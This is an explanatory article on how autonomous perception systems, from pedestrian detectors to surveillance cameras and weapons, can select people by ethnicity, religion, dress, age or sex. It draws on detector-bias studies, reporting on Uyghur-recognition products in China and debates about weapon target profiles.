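# Protected attributes as targeting features in autonomous perception systems

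## What does it mean for a machine to target people by a protected attribute?

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns signals from cameras and other sensors into descriptions such as "person, 40 metres ahead". Driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and some weapons have perception systems, and many of these machines act on the output before anyone checks it. Most perception systems now use trained models, which are programs that engineers fit to large collections of examples instead of writing rules by hand for what a person looks like.

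A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as religion, ethnicity, sex or age, that law or ethics forbids using as a basis for adverse treatment. A targeting feature is any property of a person that changes whether the system selects that person for an action, such as braking or firing. A machine targets people by a protected attribute when the attribute, or a proxy for it, is a targeting feature. Clothing is often such a proxy, because a camera can record a turban or a headscarf but not a belief.

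### From the sensor to the action

Suppose a woman in a headscarf crosses a road at dusk in front of such a machine. The camera records her as a patch of pixel values. A lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, may add a cluster of points, and a radar may add an echo. A detector, the first trained model in the chain, draws a box around each region of the signal that resembles a person. The model represents her patch as a list of numbers called an embedding. No single number has to be labeled "headscarf" or "woman", but the list as a whole may hold enough information to recover both. Further layers compress the embedding into a classification score for each category, such as 0.62 for "pedestrian".

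Next, the system applies a threshold that somebody chose, the score above which it treats a detection or match as real. With the threshold at 0.5, the system registers the woman as a pedestrian, but at 0.7 it proceeds as if that stretch of road were empty. A decision rule then combines the remaining detections with distance, speed and other relevant information, and the machine acts on the result.

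Real products blur these steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar signals into objects, descriptions and embeddings, while a vision-language model (trained on images and text together) interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car, which a separate layer then checks. The encoder breaks the scene into dozens of individual objects, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, and Tesla and Wayve describe similar systems. Because embeddings pass between the parts alongside the named objects, a trace of the headscarf could affect the car's path even if no component output the word, and an engineer who read only the list of objects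 would miss it.

Cars, robots and weapons can share most of this chain but differ at the last step. A car that detects the woman slows down or steers round her, so selection benefits her. A delivery robot stops for a person, while a security robot might follow one and alert a guard. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) treats pedestrian detection as a component of mobile robots in general, with cars as one example. A weapon compares what it detects with a target profile, which is the set of conditions, written or learned, that must hold before it applies force.

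People still do much of the selecting in advance. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari explains that humans choose the category of target, build the profile and set the confidence that a match must reach, and the machine then picks the individual target. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area, compares radar emissions with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives at the source when it finds a match. The SPICE-250 goes further and compares camera images with learned representations of target types, so it relies on features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. A radar has no religion or other protected attribute, but if a military used the same arrangement against people, the visual features in the profile would determine whom the weapon attacked.

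### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A false positive occurs when the system flags someone it should leave alone, and a false negative occurs when it misses someone it should find. Auditors compare groups by turning these counts into rates. The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number the system should have left alone. The false negative rate, which pedestrian detection researchers call the miss rate, is the number of people missed divided by the number the system should have found. The counts below are invented, with a thousand people in each group.

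| Group | Rightly selected | Wrongly missed | Wrongly selected | Rightly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 18 | 882 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |

For group A, the false negative rate is 10 / (90 + 10), or 10%, and the false positive rate is 18 / (18 + 882), or 2%. The same calculations for group B give 20% and 5%. The system classifies more than 95% of people correctly overall, but more than a third of its selections in group B (45 of 125) are mistakes, compared with a sixth in group A.

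Raising the threshold reduces wrongful selections but causes more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. An engineer could equalize one of these error rates across groups by giving each group its own threshold. The machine would then have to sort people by group before deciding about them, which makes the attribute part of the decision rule.

Both rates depend on what counts as a correct answer, and in practice one of them can't always be measured. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images. They counted a pedestrian as found if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box was more than half of the two boxes' combined area. They reported only miss rates. They had labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden, so an apparent false positive might have been a real person without a label.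 And when a detector mistakes a lamp post for a pedestrian, the error can't be assigned to an ethnic group. But a weapon that chooses among people makes its false positives on people, so in principle an auditor can count them by group.

### When a miss does the harm, and when selection does

For a car, the most dangerous error in the table is a missed person, because a miss can kill. A false alarm makes the car brake for nothing, which can cause a crash but usually only delays it a few seconds. Li and colleagues found that the eight detectors missed, on average, 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The more accurate detectors had a higher ratio of child to adult miss rates. Faster R-CNN, one of the best, missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children. Brandão had earlier found that all 24 of the top methods on a standard benchmark missed children more often than adults.

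Other gaps were smaller or less stable. The detectors in Li and colleagues' study missed men and women at almost the same rate during the day, about 17%, but at night they missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men. The evidence on skin tone conflicts. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier work in which detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians more often, whereas Li and colleagues found an average gap of 0.44 percentage points. When individual detectors in their study showed a significant difference, they missed lighter-skinned people more often.

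Clothing can change the outcome by itself. In tests described in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American crash-testing body, drove three cars at 25 mph towards a dummy in different outfits. Under weak street lighting, a Honda CR-V slowed by an average of 9% when the dummy wore black and 95% when it wore white, but didn't slow when it wore a reflective jacket. Neither the Honda nor a Mazda CX-5 slowed for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs. A Subaru Forester stopped short of the dummy in every run but one.

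The direction of the effect depends on the car. The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports a similar test at night. A Honda Accord avoided a dummy in ordinary clothes in two of five runs and a dummy in high-visibility gear in none of five. A Chevrolet Malibu did better with the high-visibility gear, avoiding the dummy in three runs rather than one. With only five runs per condition, differences of two could be luck. Still, together with the IIHS results, they make it hard to assume that a braking system ignores what people wear. Neither organisation dressed its dummy in a robe, a turban or a headscarf, so the tests don't show how the cars would respond to religious dress.

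With a weapon, a false positive is the more dangerous error for the person being classified, because it may kill them, whereas a false negative leaves them unharmed by the weapon. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, define a false positive in targeting as mistaking a non-threat for a threat, and a false negative as mistaking a threat for a non-threat. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of a system trained to treat groups of armed men as targets and used where people carry rifles to hunt or celebrate. They expect the risk to be greatest when fighters wear no uniform, because the profile must then rely on assumptions about behaviour and appearance.

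Misses are also dangerous in the same operation, though, if a military also uses a model to estimate how many civilians are near a target. Bruun and Bo point out that a model trained on data with few wheelchair users may fail to count them, and the attackers would then underestimate the harm. An auditor therefore has to ask what happens to a person after the model detects or misses them before deciding which error rate to worry about.

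### Systems that act and systems that advise

A wrongful selection causes immediate harm only if the machine itself acts on it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that most definitions of an autonomous weapon are based on its capacity to select and engage targets without human intervention. Decision-support systems produce assessments, predictions and recommendations but apply no force. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, makes much the same distinction and adds that a weapon still fits the description when a human has set the parameters of the target. Some systems are close to the boundary. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) distinguishes "last mile targeting", in which AI may take over for a weapon that has limited autonomy or has lost contact with its operator.

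Bruun and Bo write that misidentification by an autonomous weapon causes harm directly, while a decision-support system causes harm only if its user acts on a flawed recommendation. The user is therefore a safeguard, but perhaps a weak one. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output as objective, and of work too fast-paced to leave much time to correct it.

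Misreading a model's output can also add an error that the model did not make. *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a hypothetical autonomous monitoring system that treats another algorithm's score for "uncertainty about an individual's identity" as the probability that the individual is a terrorist. A person could make the same mistake. If the uncertainty scores were higher for faces from one ethnic group, this mistake would cast suspicion on the whole group.

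### Four situations that share the word "bias"

Writers disagree on what "bias" means. UNIDIR uses it neutrally for any deviation from a standard, and distinguishes statistical bias, such as predictions that differ from actual frequencies, from moral bias, which departs from a moral norm. Blanchard and Bruun found that governments disagree on whether bias is inherently bad, and proposed using the word only for skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different treatment of social groups. Under either usage, the word can cover four different situations, and only some of them amount to targeting people by a protected attribute.

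The clearest case is a decision rule that contains the attribute. For example, a guard robot runs an ethnicity classifier and stops everyone to whom it assigns a particular label. This is targeting by the attribute even if the classifier never makes a mistake. Error rates may not reveal it, because they measure departures from what the system was meant to do, and this robot does what its owner intended. Using age, gender or race as an indicator of combatant status, which Blanchard and Bruun warn about, is another example. They call such an indicator a proxy, but the system in their example uses the protected attribute itself.

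More often, "proxy" means a feature that is correlated with the attribute and can stand in for it. For example, a drone might have no instruction about religion but follow anyone in a long robe, in a district where only one religious community wears robes. This too counts as targeting by the attribute, because the drone selects members of that community by their robes, as it would if it had been instructed to select them by religion.

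However, a feature's correlation with a protected attribute is not enough to show that a machine targets people by that attribute. UNIDIR describes an employer whose algorithm selects warehouse workers by their ability to lift 40 kilograms. The employer may hire more men than women without being morally biased, because the job requires the lifting. A reasonable test is whether the feature would still belong in the rule if its correlation with the attribute disappeared. The lifting requirement passes this test, but the robe fails unless there is evidence that it separates fighters from civilians. The same kind of evidence would be needed for prepaid phone cards, which Bruun and Bo say a military might treat as a sign of enemy status although many migrant workers use them.

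A system may also make more errors on one group without targeting it by a protected attribute. For example, a car's detector may miss children more often than adults. Li and colleagues suspect that size is the cause, since children fill smaller boxes in the image and small boxes give a detector less information. If the detector misses distant adults of the same height in pixels at least as often, the cause is the lack of information, not age. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* applies a similar test to pose, checking whether gaps in miss rate persist among pedestrians of similar size. The child is in danger either way, and unequal errors may be unlawful whatever their cause. They are evidence that the system might be responding to a protected attribute, but confirming this requires a further test.

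Finally, the attribute may be readable from the embedding without affecting the output. An engineer can train a probe, a small classifier that reads an attribute out of an embedding, to identify which pedestrians wear headscarves. If the car still brakes at the same distance for the same woman with or without one, this is not targeting. A probe can therefore succeed on a system that doesn't use the attribute to decide how to treat people. But anyone who later retrains the model or rewrites the decision rule could use that information.

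## Can a system be told to look for an ethnicity, a religion or a kind of clothing?

Yes, and police forces in China have explicitly asked for this capability. Since at least 2018, Chinese companies have tested and advertised software that labels a face as Uyghur. For weapons, concern rests more on argument and on how people have chosen targets without such software. Newer models that accept a typed phrase complicate both cases because nobody has to build in the category beforehand.

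### Ethnicity recognition in Chinese video surveillance

In November 2019 IPVM, an American research firm that covers the surveillance industry, reported on a camera listed on the Chinese website of Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment. According to the product page, the camera could analyse a person's sex, skin colour and ethnicity, with Uyghur and Han as the examples. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in north-western China, where the government has subjected them to mass detention and intensive surveillance. The Han make up more than 90% of China's population. The camera could also, according to the page, tell whether a person had a beard or wore glasses, a mask or a cap. Hikvision claimed at least 90% accuracy. It deleted the page, which had been online for about seven months, after IPVM asked about it, and declined to comment.

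A company is unlikely to build ethnicity detection by accident. In *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, an expert report to an unofficial tribunal in London, Healy (2021) explains that ethnicity detection differs from face recognition, although companies often market them together. Face recognition matches a face to an individual, while ethnicity detection assigns it to a group. To build ethnicity detection, a company would need people to label thousands of images by ethnicity, which Healy estimates would take thousands of hours.

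Another document shows that two companies tested such a function together. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a confidential report, dated January 2018, that Huawei had left on its website. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers and cloud platform for the test, and Megvii, one of China's largest face recognition companies, supplied the software. The testers listed a "Uyghur alert" among the software's basic functions and recorded that it passed. They also recorded a pass for determining ethnicity in general. They did not say where anyone used the software.

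Huawei told IPVM that this was "simply a test" with no real-world application, and later said that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said that its products were not designed to target or label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called the report "purely slander" and said that facial recognition in public places did not target any particular group. Huawei may be right that nobody deployed this combination of products. Megvii's denial is harder to accept, because its software is unlikely to have passed the test without a function for identifying ethnic groups.

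The patents are weaker evidence, since a company can patent something it never sells. Healy found a July 2018 application by Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences for a system that would classify passers-by as Han or Uyghur. An application by Megvii had five categories: Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur and unknown. SenseTime, another large face recognition company, gave the example of searching for a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard. Biometric Update's *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed* reports the companies' replies. Huawei said racial identification had never been part of the project and asked the patent office for permission to remove the reference. Megvii said that it would withdraw one application because readers could misunderstand its wording, and that another predated its code of ethics. SenseTime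 and four other companies said the references did not reflect the intended use of their systems.

Healy quotes a December 2019 document in which Dahua, the second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, described "real-time Uyghur warnings" as a feature of its policing software. If a camera registered a face as Uyghur, the software could automatically send a report to the police. A March 2020 Dahua document included a category for Uyghurs with "hidden terrorist inclinations", with no explanation of how the software would recognise them. Dahua had earlier denied selling an "ethnicity-focused recognition function", according to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*.

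Dell, a Western company, also used race in its marketing. In 2019 it promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" on its Chinese social media account, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025). The Denver Gazette's *Finger pushing* identifies Dell's partner as the surveillance firm Yitu and the intended customers as Chinese police. Dell replied that it conducts "rigorous due diligence" to comply with American export controls.

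### What the police ordered

Tenders, the documents in which public bodies invite bids, are better evidence of what buyers wanted than companies' advertisements are. IPVM found 12 Chinese government projects from January 2018 to October 2019 that required Uyghur recognition. All were outside Xinjiang, in places ranging from a district of Beijing to a city in Guangxi, in the far south, and most of the buyers were police. In Gansu, according to Healy, the buyer wanted software that would automatically label each captured face with age, gender and "ethnicity (Han and Uyghur)".

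Healy describes a 2017 draft national standard from the Ministry of Public Security that listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" as an attribute for face recognition systems to report. The ministry did not publish that draft, but a similar standard from the same year listed "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming any group. These functions were officially only recommended, but one supplier of the standards told customers to treat "recommended" as mandatory. Healy infers from the tenders that "ethnicity" in the standards is shorthand for "Uyghur".

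The draft required only 70% accuracy, as IPVM points out. Neither that figure nor Hikvision's 90% means much without knowing how many of the people passing a camera are Uyghur. Suppose that a classifier is right with probability *a* about members of the group and equally often right about everyone else, and that the group makes up a share *p* of passers-by. The share of alarms that are correct is then

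*ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)).

If 1% of a crowd of 100,000 is Uyghur, a classifier that is 90% accurate will flag 900 Uyghurs and 9,900 other people, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. At 70% accuracy, the share falls to about 2%. If half the crowd were Uyghur, 90% of the more accurate classifier's alarms would be correct, but in most of the places that issued the 12 tenders, the police were probably ordering a system that would mostly flag people who weren't Uyghur. The Uyghurs it flagged correctly would still have been singled out for their ethnicity.

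Some authorities also use ethnicity directly as a criterion for deciding whom to watch. Fortune reports that administrators in Xinjiang often gave people scores out of 100, with deductions for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55 or simply being Uyghur. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* describes a tender in Hangzhou, in eastern China, that named Uyghur university students as "people of concern". The police wanted software to calculate a terrorism risk index for each group they monitored and to raise an alarm for "abnormal" behaviour. This included gatherings at religious sites, so religion entered the criteria through location and behaviour. The police did not need cameras to infer anyone's ethnicity, because Chinese identity cards state it.

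### The record since 2020

Hikvision eventually told the Danish newspaper *Politiken* that its recognition function had not focused on any single ethnic group and that it had removed the function by updating its cameras' firmware. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* notes that Hikvision gave no proof, and that the company's own product page had named Uyghurs. The statement may have referred to an older function that only sorted people into "ethnic minority" or not, in which case it would not establish whether Hikvision had removed Uyghur recognition.

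Two later documents cast doubt on the claim. In December 2022, a county government on the southern island of Hainan awarded a $6 million contract that included a Hikvision product whose "Standard Configuration" included Uyghur detection, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). Ten months later, Rollet and Kashga (2023), in *China*, reported that the programming guide for Hikvision's latest platform still included a query customers could run on a face, "are they an ethnic minority". When IPVM asked about the guide, Hikvision deleted it and did not reply.

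The newest evidence is broader but less specific. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, used procurement records to trace surveillance suppliers in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It found that police bureaus were buying AI-based biometric technology. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng 2026) puts the number of records at 346,298. The official terms the researchers used to search the records included "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm".

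That phrase shows that officials had a name for the function, but not how many cameras perform it. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) explains that the researchers flagged a contract if it contained at least two of 165 surveillance terms, most of which need not relate to ethnicity. They flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, and police bureaus were the buyers in 55. They also warned that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on public websites. The documents therefore establish that companies were still offering ethnicity recognition, and officials still ordering it, in the 2020s, but not how widely it is used today.

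### Target profiles in weapons

When an alarm goes off in a police control room, an officer decides what happens next, but an autonomous weapon applies force when its sensor data match the target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British weapons campaign group Article 36, uses landmines as an example. An anti-personnel mine might explode under any weight above 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under any weight above 150. The anti-personnel mine is intended for enemy soldiers, but its only sensor measures pressure, so a child or a goat also fits the profile. A profile is always an approximation of the intended target, so the people who use the weapon need to know what else fits it.

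The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) observes that because autonomous weapons respond to generalised profiles, the user cannot determine in advance who or what they will strike. How much this matters depends on the profile and the place. A torpedo set to detect the acoustic signature of one enemy ship will rarely match anything else, but a munition that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines will match every lorry on a road, so its user has to know whether civilians drive there.

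A profile based on a uniform differs from both because it selects people. Its advantage over profiles based on bodies is that a uniform is a public sign of membership in an armed force, and soldiers can take it off. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) draws this contrast, arguing that distinctions based on characteristics a person can't easily change, such as sex, are especially hard to justify, unlike those based on insignia. But a uniform does not settle whether someone is a lawful target, because a soldier who is unconscious or trying to surrender may still be wearing one. Article 36 also doubts that any visible marker of combatant status would be reliable enough where civilians might be present.

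Bruun and Bo warned that the problem grows when fighters wear no uniform. Their role in an armed group or their part in the fighting then makes them lawful targets, but a camera can't record either directly. It can record clothing and movement, the presence of a rifle, and a rough impression of sex and age, so these become the obvious features to build a profile from. Article 36 argues that even a firearm, combined with data on the person's clothes, gestures, height and location, would not show that the person holding it was a valid target.

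Chandler (2021), in *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a report for UNIDIR, describes a training exercise that avoided this difficulty by representing every enemy fighter as a red balloon. Military cadets programmed small robotic tanks, each armed with a spear, to attack the red balloons and spare balloons of other colours, which stood for civilians. Some cadets programmed their tanks cautiously, while others let them pop civilian balloons freely. Chandler asks what data could replace colour in a war without uniforms. If engineers used records of the war in Afghanistan, she expects the system would mark men of military age as potential targets and women and children as non-combatants, and might rely on local dress or head coverings.

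Engineers could also use the attribute to define an exception. Some proposals would have a weapon hold its fire if it detected a protected person or object. Article 36 objects that the law already presumes people to be civilians, whereas such a weapon would spare only those who matched a profile of a civilian. A similar problem would arise if the weapon spared anyone who looked like a woman or a child, because sex and age would then decide who lost the protection, even though nobody had written "attack men" into the profile.

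### The "military-age male" as a precedent

People have used these categories without a trained model. Some attacks in the American drone campaigns of the 2000s and 2010s were "signature strikes", in which the attackers did not know who the targets were but judged that they showed a pattern associated with terrorist activity. Article 36 describes the targets as groups of men with certain defining characteristics, and cites criticism that the categories behind the strikes weakened the protection of civilian men of "military age".

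Fisher (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Warfare, and Bias*, summarises the work of Sarah Shoker, a researcher on gender and drone warfare. Shoker argued that the Bush and Obama administrations had a lower threshold for killing men than women because of biases about gender, age, ethnicity and religion. On this account, the combination of being male, of a certain age and from a certain population, rather than any one attribute, reduced the amount of other evidence that the attackers required. A trained model could reproduce that pattern if its designers gave each attribute some weight, and no single attribute would then look decisive in the profile.

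The category also affected how officials counted the dead. Article 36 recalls the suggestion that, in American assessments of drone strikes, "military-age" men could be assumed to be combatants. If a strike killed ten military-age men, of whom four were fighters and six were civilians, the record would show ten combatants. An auditor who treated that record as correct would miss all six false positives. Article 36 asks why a category that was good enough for classifying people after a strike would not also seem good enough for selecting them before one.

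Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza came close to this. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, says that Lavender marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Lavender only recommended targets. Citing reporting by *+972 Magazine*, Acheson adds that human supervision amounted to checking that the selected person was male, which one source said took about 20 seconds. This check could catch a woman selected by mistake, but it offered no protection to a civilian man.

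### Categories supplied as a phrase

Hikvision's camera had a fixed list of outputs, and outsiders could object to "Uyghur" because it was on the list. A vision-language model doesn't need such a list. Verkada, an American company that sells security cameras, says that its search tool builds on a publicly available model, trained to place related images and texts close together and unrelated ones far apart. When a user types a phrase, the system compares it with the stored images and returns the nearest ones, so the category is whatever the user typed. A user can therefore search for a proxy for religion, such as a headscarf or a turban, even if the model has no output for any religion.

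American police already search for people by their appearance. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reviewed data on searches in a system from Flock, a company best known for its number plate cameras. Officers had looked for specific people at least hundreds of times, with phrases such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches mentioned the person's race or signs of political affiliation.

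Such a search isn't always discriminatory. If a witness saw a thief in an orange vest, searching for an orange vest is a way to find one suspect, and a headscarf could appear in a description for the same reason. But a standing instruction to report everyone who wears a headscarf selects a group without a particular suspect. The same words can be used for both purposes. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* lists both natural-language search and real-time alerts among the product's features. If an operator could attach an alert to any description of a person, the description would work much like a target profile, except that a match would trigger an alert instead of a weapon.

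Vendors have tried to restrict what users can search for. Verkada prohibits search terms that relate to race, ethnicity or nationality and logs searches, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verkada AI-powered search*. Flock Safety also advertises moderation tools and audit logs, yet officers entered a race in some of the searches that 404 Media reviewed. A filter can catch the word "Uyghur" fairly easily, but clothing is harder to filter because searching for it is one of the product's main uses. Verkada's customers are supposed to be able to find a "person wearing helmet", and a search for a person wearing a turban has the same form. The vendor would have to decide which garments to block, one by one, and would sometimes block a legitimate description.

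These models also change where reviewers can find evidence of discrimination. A reviewer can read the product documentation for a system with a fixed list, as IPVM did, but needs a record of operators' requests if the system accepts typed phrases. Those requests can change from one day to the next. Article 36 anticipated part of this difficulty for weapons. It accepts that a military may change a profile between uses if someone has approved the new profile and the commander understands it, but argues that a profile that changes during use undermines the legal judgement made beforehand. Typed phrases make such changes very easy, and a legal review of the model alone would not cover the phrases that someone might later give it.

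A system of this kind can rank images for any phrase, including one that names nothing visible, so a result does not show that the phrase picked out the right people. If someone searched for a person of a particular religion, the highest-ranked images would be those most resembling the pictures found with similar words in the training data. The user might see a page of plausible faces and assume that they belonged to people of that religion.

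### Could someone build a weapon to attack an ethnic group?

Most discussion of bias in weapons concerns mistakes, but Acheson, who directs the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, argues that someone could deliberately program a weapon to target people with certain "markers" or identities. Article 36, more cautiously, expects many people to find such targeting plainly unacceptable, but thinks it plausible that some would defend social identity markers, in a certain context, as sufficient grounds for treating people as combatants. On that view, the danger comes less from an openly genocidal order than from a claim that everyone of a certain description in a certain district is an enemy.

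Existing technology gives the argument some support. Companies have sold software that labels faces by ethnicity and sends an alarm, and manufacturers have separately built weapons that recognise targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) names two loitering munitions that were already in use, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the Russian KUB-BLA. A United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2s programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, and the KUB-BLA is said to classify targets by visual identification. But Stop Killer Robots does not report that either weapon selects people by ethnicity, religion or dress. In Acheson's military examples, signature strikes and Lavender, people choose or approve the targets. The documented cases of ethnicity recognition come from surveillance and online moderation, and none involves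 a weapon.

The software might also be inaccurate. IPVM expected serious errors in Uyghur recognition because it depends on subtle, unreliable differences between faces, which are harder to see in poor video. A drone looking down from a distance would often have a worse view than a street camera. This is a good reason to doubt any claim of precision, but it offers limited reassurance, because someone who meant to terrorise a community might not care about hitting others as well. And as the calculation for the police cameras showed, even a crude classifier would be right most of the time where most people belonged to the group.

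A state can persecute an ethnic group without such a machine. Governments can identify people from lists, by neighbourhood and, in China's case, from identity cards that state ethnicity, and people have committed ethnic massacres without any software. This suggests that ethnicity recognition would add little where a state already controls the population. It might add more where attackers have no such records, or where they would otherwise need large numbers of people to do the killing, some of whom might refuse.

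Rules or technical standards might not stop a government determined to have such a weapon. But surveillance suppliers do seem to respond to exposure, at least on paper: Huawei asked to amend its patent application, Megvii promised to withdraw one of its own, and Hikvision said it had removed the function. Hikvision's 2023 programming guide refers to ethnic minorities, which is a reason not to rely on such promises without inspecting the product.

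## How can training data teach a system to treat people differently when nobody asked it to?

A perception system can treat groups differently even if no tender, patent or typed phrase mentions them. When engineers fit a model to examples, a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the right answers. The program keeps whatever reduces the loss and does not distinguish features that matter for the task from those that merely occur alongside the right answer. Engineers rarely know which features a large model relies on.

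Four faults in training data can make a system treat groups differently. The data may include too few examples of one group, or people may have labelled the examples in a biased way. A garment may be correlated with one label in the training data but not in the world, which is called a spurious correlation. Engineers also often build on a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained on text and pictures from the internet, and their system can inherit the stereotypes in that material.

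### Too few examples of a group

A model tends to make more mistakes about people who are rare in its training data. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) distinguishes two reasons. A small group provides less information about how its members vary in appearance. It also contributes little to the loss, which normally counts every example equally, so the model can do badly on the group without much penalty. The paper's training images, from streets in New York and the San Francisco area, included 2,724 pedestrians with lighter skin and 789 with darker skin, so the lighter-skinned group could have up to 3.5 times as much influence on the model.

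The lack of information is hard to fix without more pictures, but an engineer can correct the imbalance in the loss by giving mistakes about the smaller group more weight. Wilson and colleagues tested this by tripling the weight on darker-skinned pedestrians. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as the detector finds more people and falls as it makes false detections. In the strict version of their test, a detection counted only if the detector's box overlapped the true one by more than 75%, instead of the 50% that Li and colleagues required. The score for darker-skinned pedestrians rose from 53.5 to 58.3, but the score for lighter-skinned pedestrians also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4. The gap therefore narrowed only from 6.3 points to 5.1, which suggests that unequal weight in the loss caused only a small part of it.

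Scarce training data is only one of several possible reasons why detectors miss children more often than adults. Brandão's 2019 audit used 589 pedestrians from an older set of urban photographs, of whom 7% were children. Of the 33 detection methods in the benchmark, 27 missed children more often than adults, and the miss rate for children was on average 1.3 times as high. Brandão suggested that the best methods had adapted too closely to data consisting mostly of adults. Only 18% of the French population was under 15, and children are often in school during the day, so they seldom appear in street photographs. But children are also small, and they run, bend down and play, so a detector might miss them more often even if it were trained on plenty of examples. The audit included only about 40 children, all labelled by Brandão alone, so its data could not separate these explanations.

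Li and colleagues later checked whether the rarity of children in their test images had distorted the comparison. They randomly removed adults until only a fifth of them remained, and Faster R-CNN still missed children about 21 percentage points more often than adults, so the imbalance in the test set did not cause the gap. They used the same detectors throughout, so the check doesn't show whether more children in the training data would have helped.

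Detectors do not always do worse on the people who are rarer in the data. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* covers 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, three-quarters of whom had straight elbows. The eight detectors it tested missed people with straight elbows 4.9 percentage points more often, on average, than people with a bent one. People seen from behind were slightly rarer than those seen from the front or the side, but the detectors found them most reliably. They missed people seen from the side, who are often crossing in front of the car, 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. They also missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people whose legs were apart or bent. The detectors were trained on other image collections, where the mix of postures may have been different, but a plausible explanation is that some outlines are easier to recognise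 as a person, however many examples of the others a model has seen.

### The dispute over skin tone

Wilson and colleagues found that detectors did worse on darker-skinned pedestrians, a result later papers often cite, but the size of the gap depended on how tightly a box had to fit. Across eight detectors trained on general photographs, average precision on the strict test was 67.1 for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9 for darker-skinned ones. Under the more common standard, which only requires the overlap to exceed 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors apparently found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. Excluding partly hidden people did not close the gap on the strict test.

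The test set contained only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians. Wilson and colleagues estimated that a score based on so few people could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians. They were somewhat reassured that the gap appeared with many models and training settings, and in the larger training set. But testing more models on the same 100 people can't show how those models would do on other people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* cites the study as finding lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light, but in the original night-time images the detector scored higher on darker-skinned pedestrians, of whom there were 15.

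Li and colleagues changed their conclusion about skin tone between two versions of a study. The first version, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), reported that eight detectors missed 38.58% of darker-skinned pedestrians and 31.05% of lighter-skinned ones, a gap of about 7.5 percentage points. Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for nearly all of the gap. Each missed 38.78% of darker-skinned people and only 8% to 11% of lighter-skinned people. The other six had an average gap of about a quarter of a point.

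The final version appeared in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*. It reported the gap of only 0.44 points mentioned earlier and emphasized children instead. The large differences for YOLOX and RetinaNet had disappeared. In dry weather, for example, YOLOX missed 4.19% of lighter-skinned pedestrians and 3.47% of darker-skinned ones. In the first version, two different detectors had missed exactly the same share of darker-skinned people, which may point to a processing error. The age gap hardly changed, from 19.67 points to 20.14. Anyone who cites the 2023 title as evidence is relying on a result that Li and colleagues no longer report.

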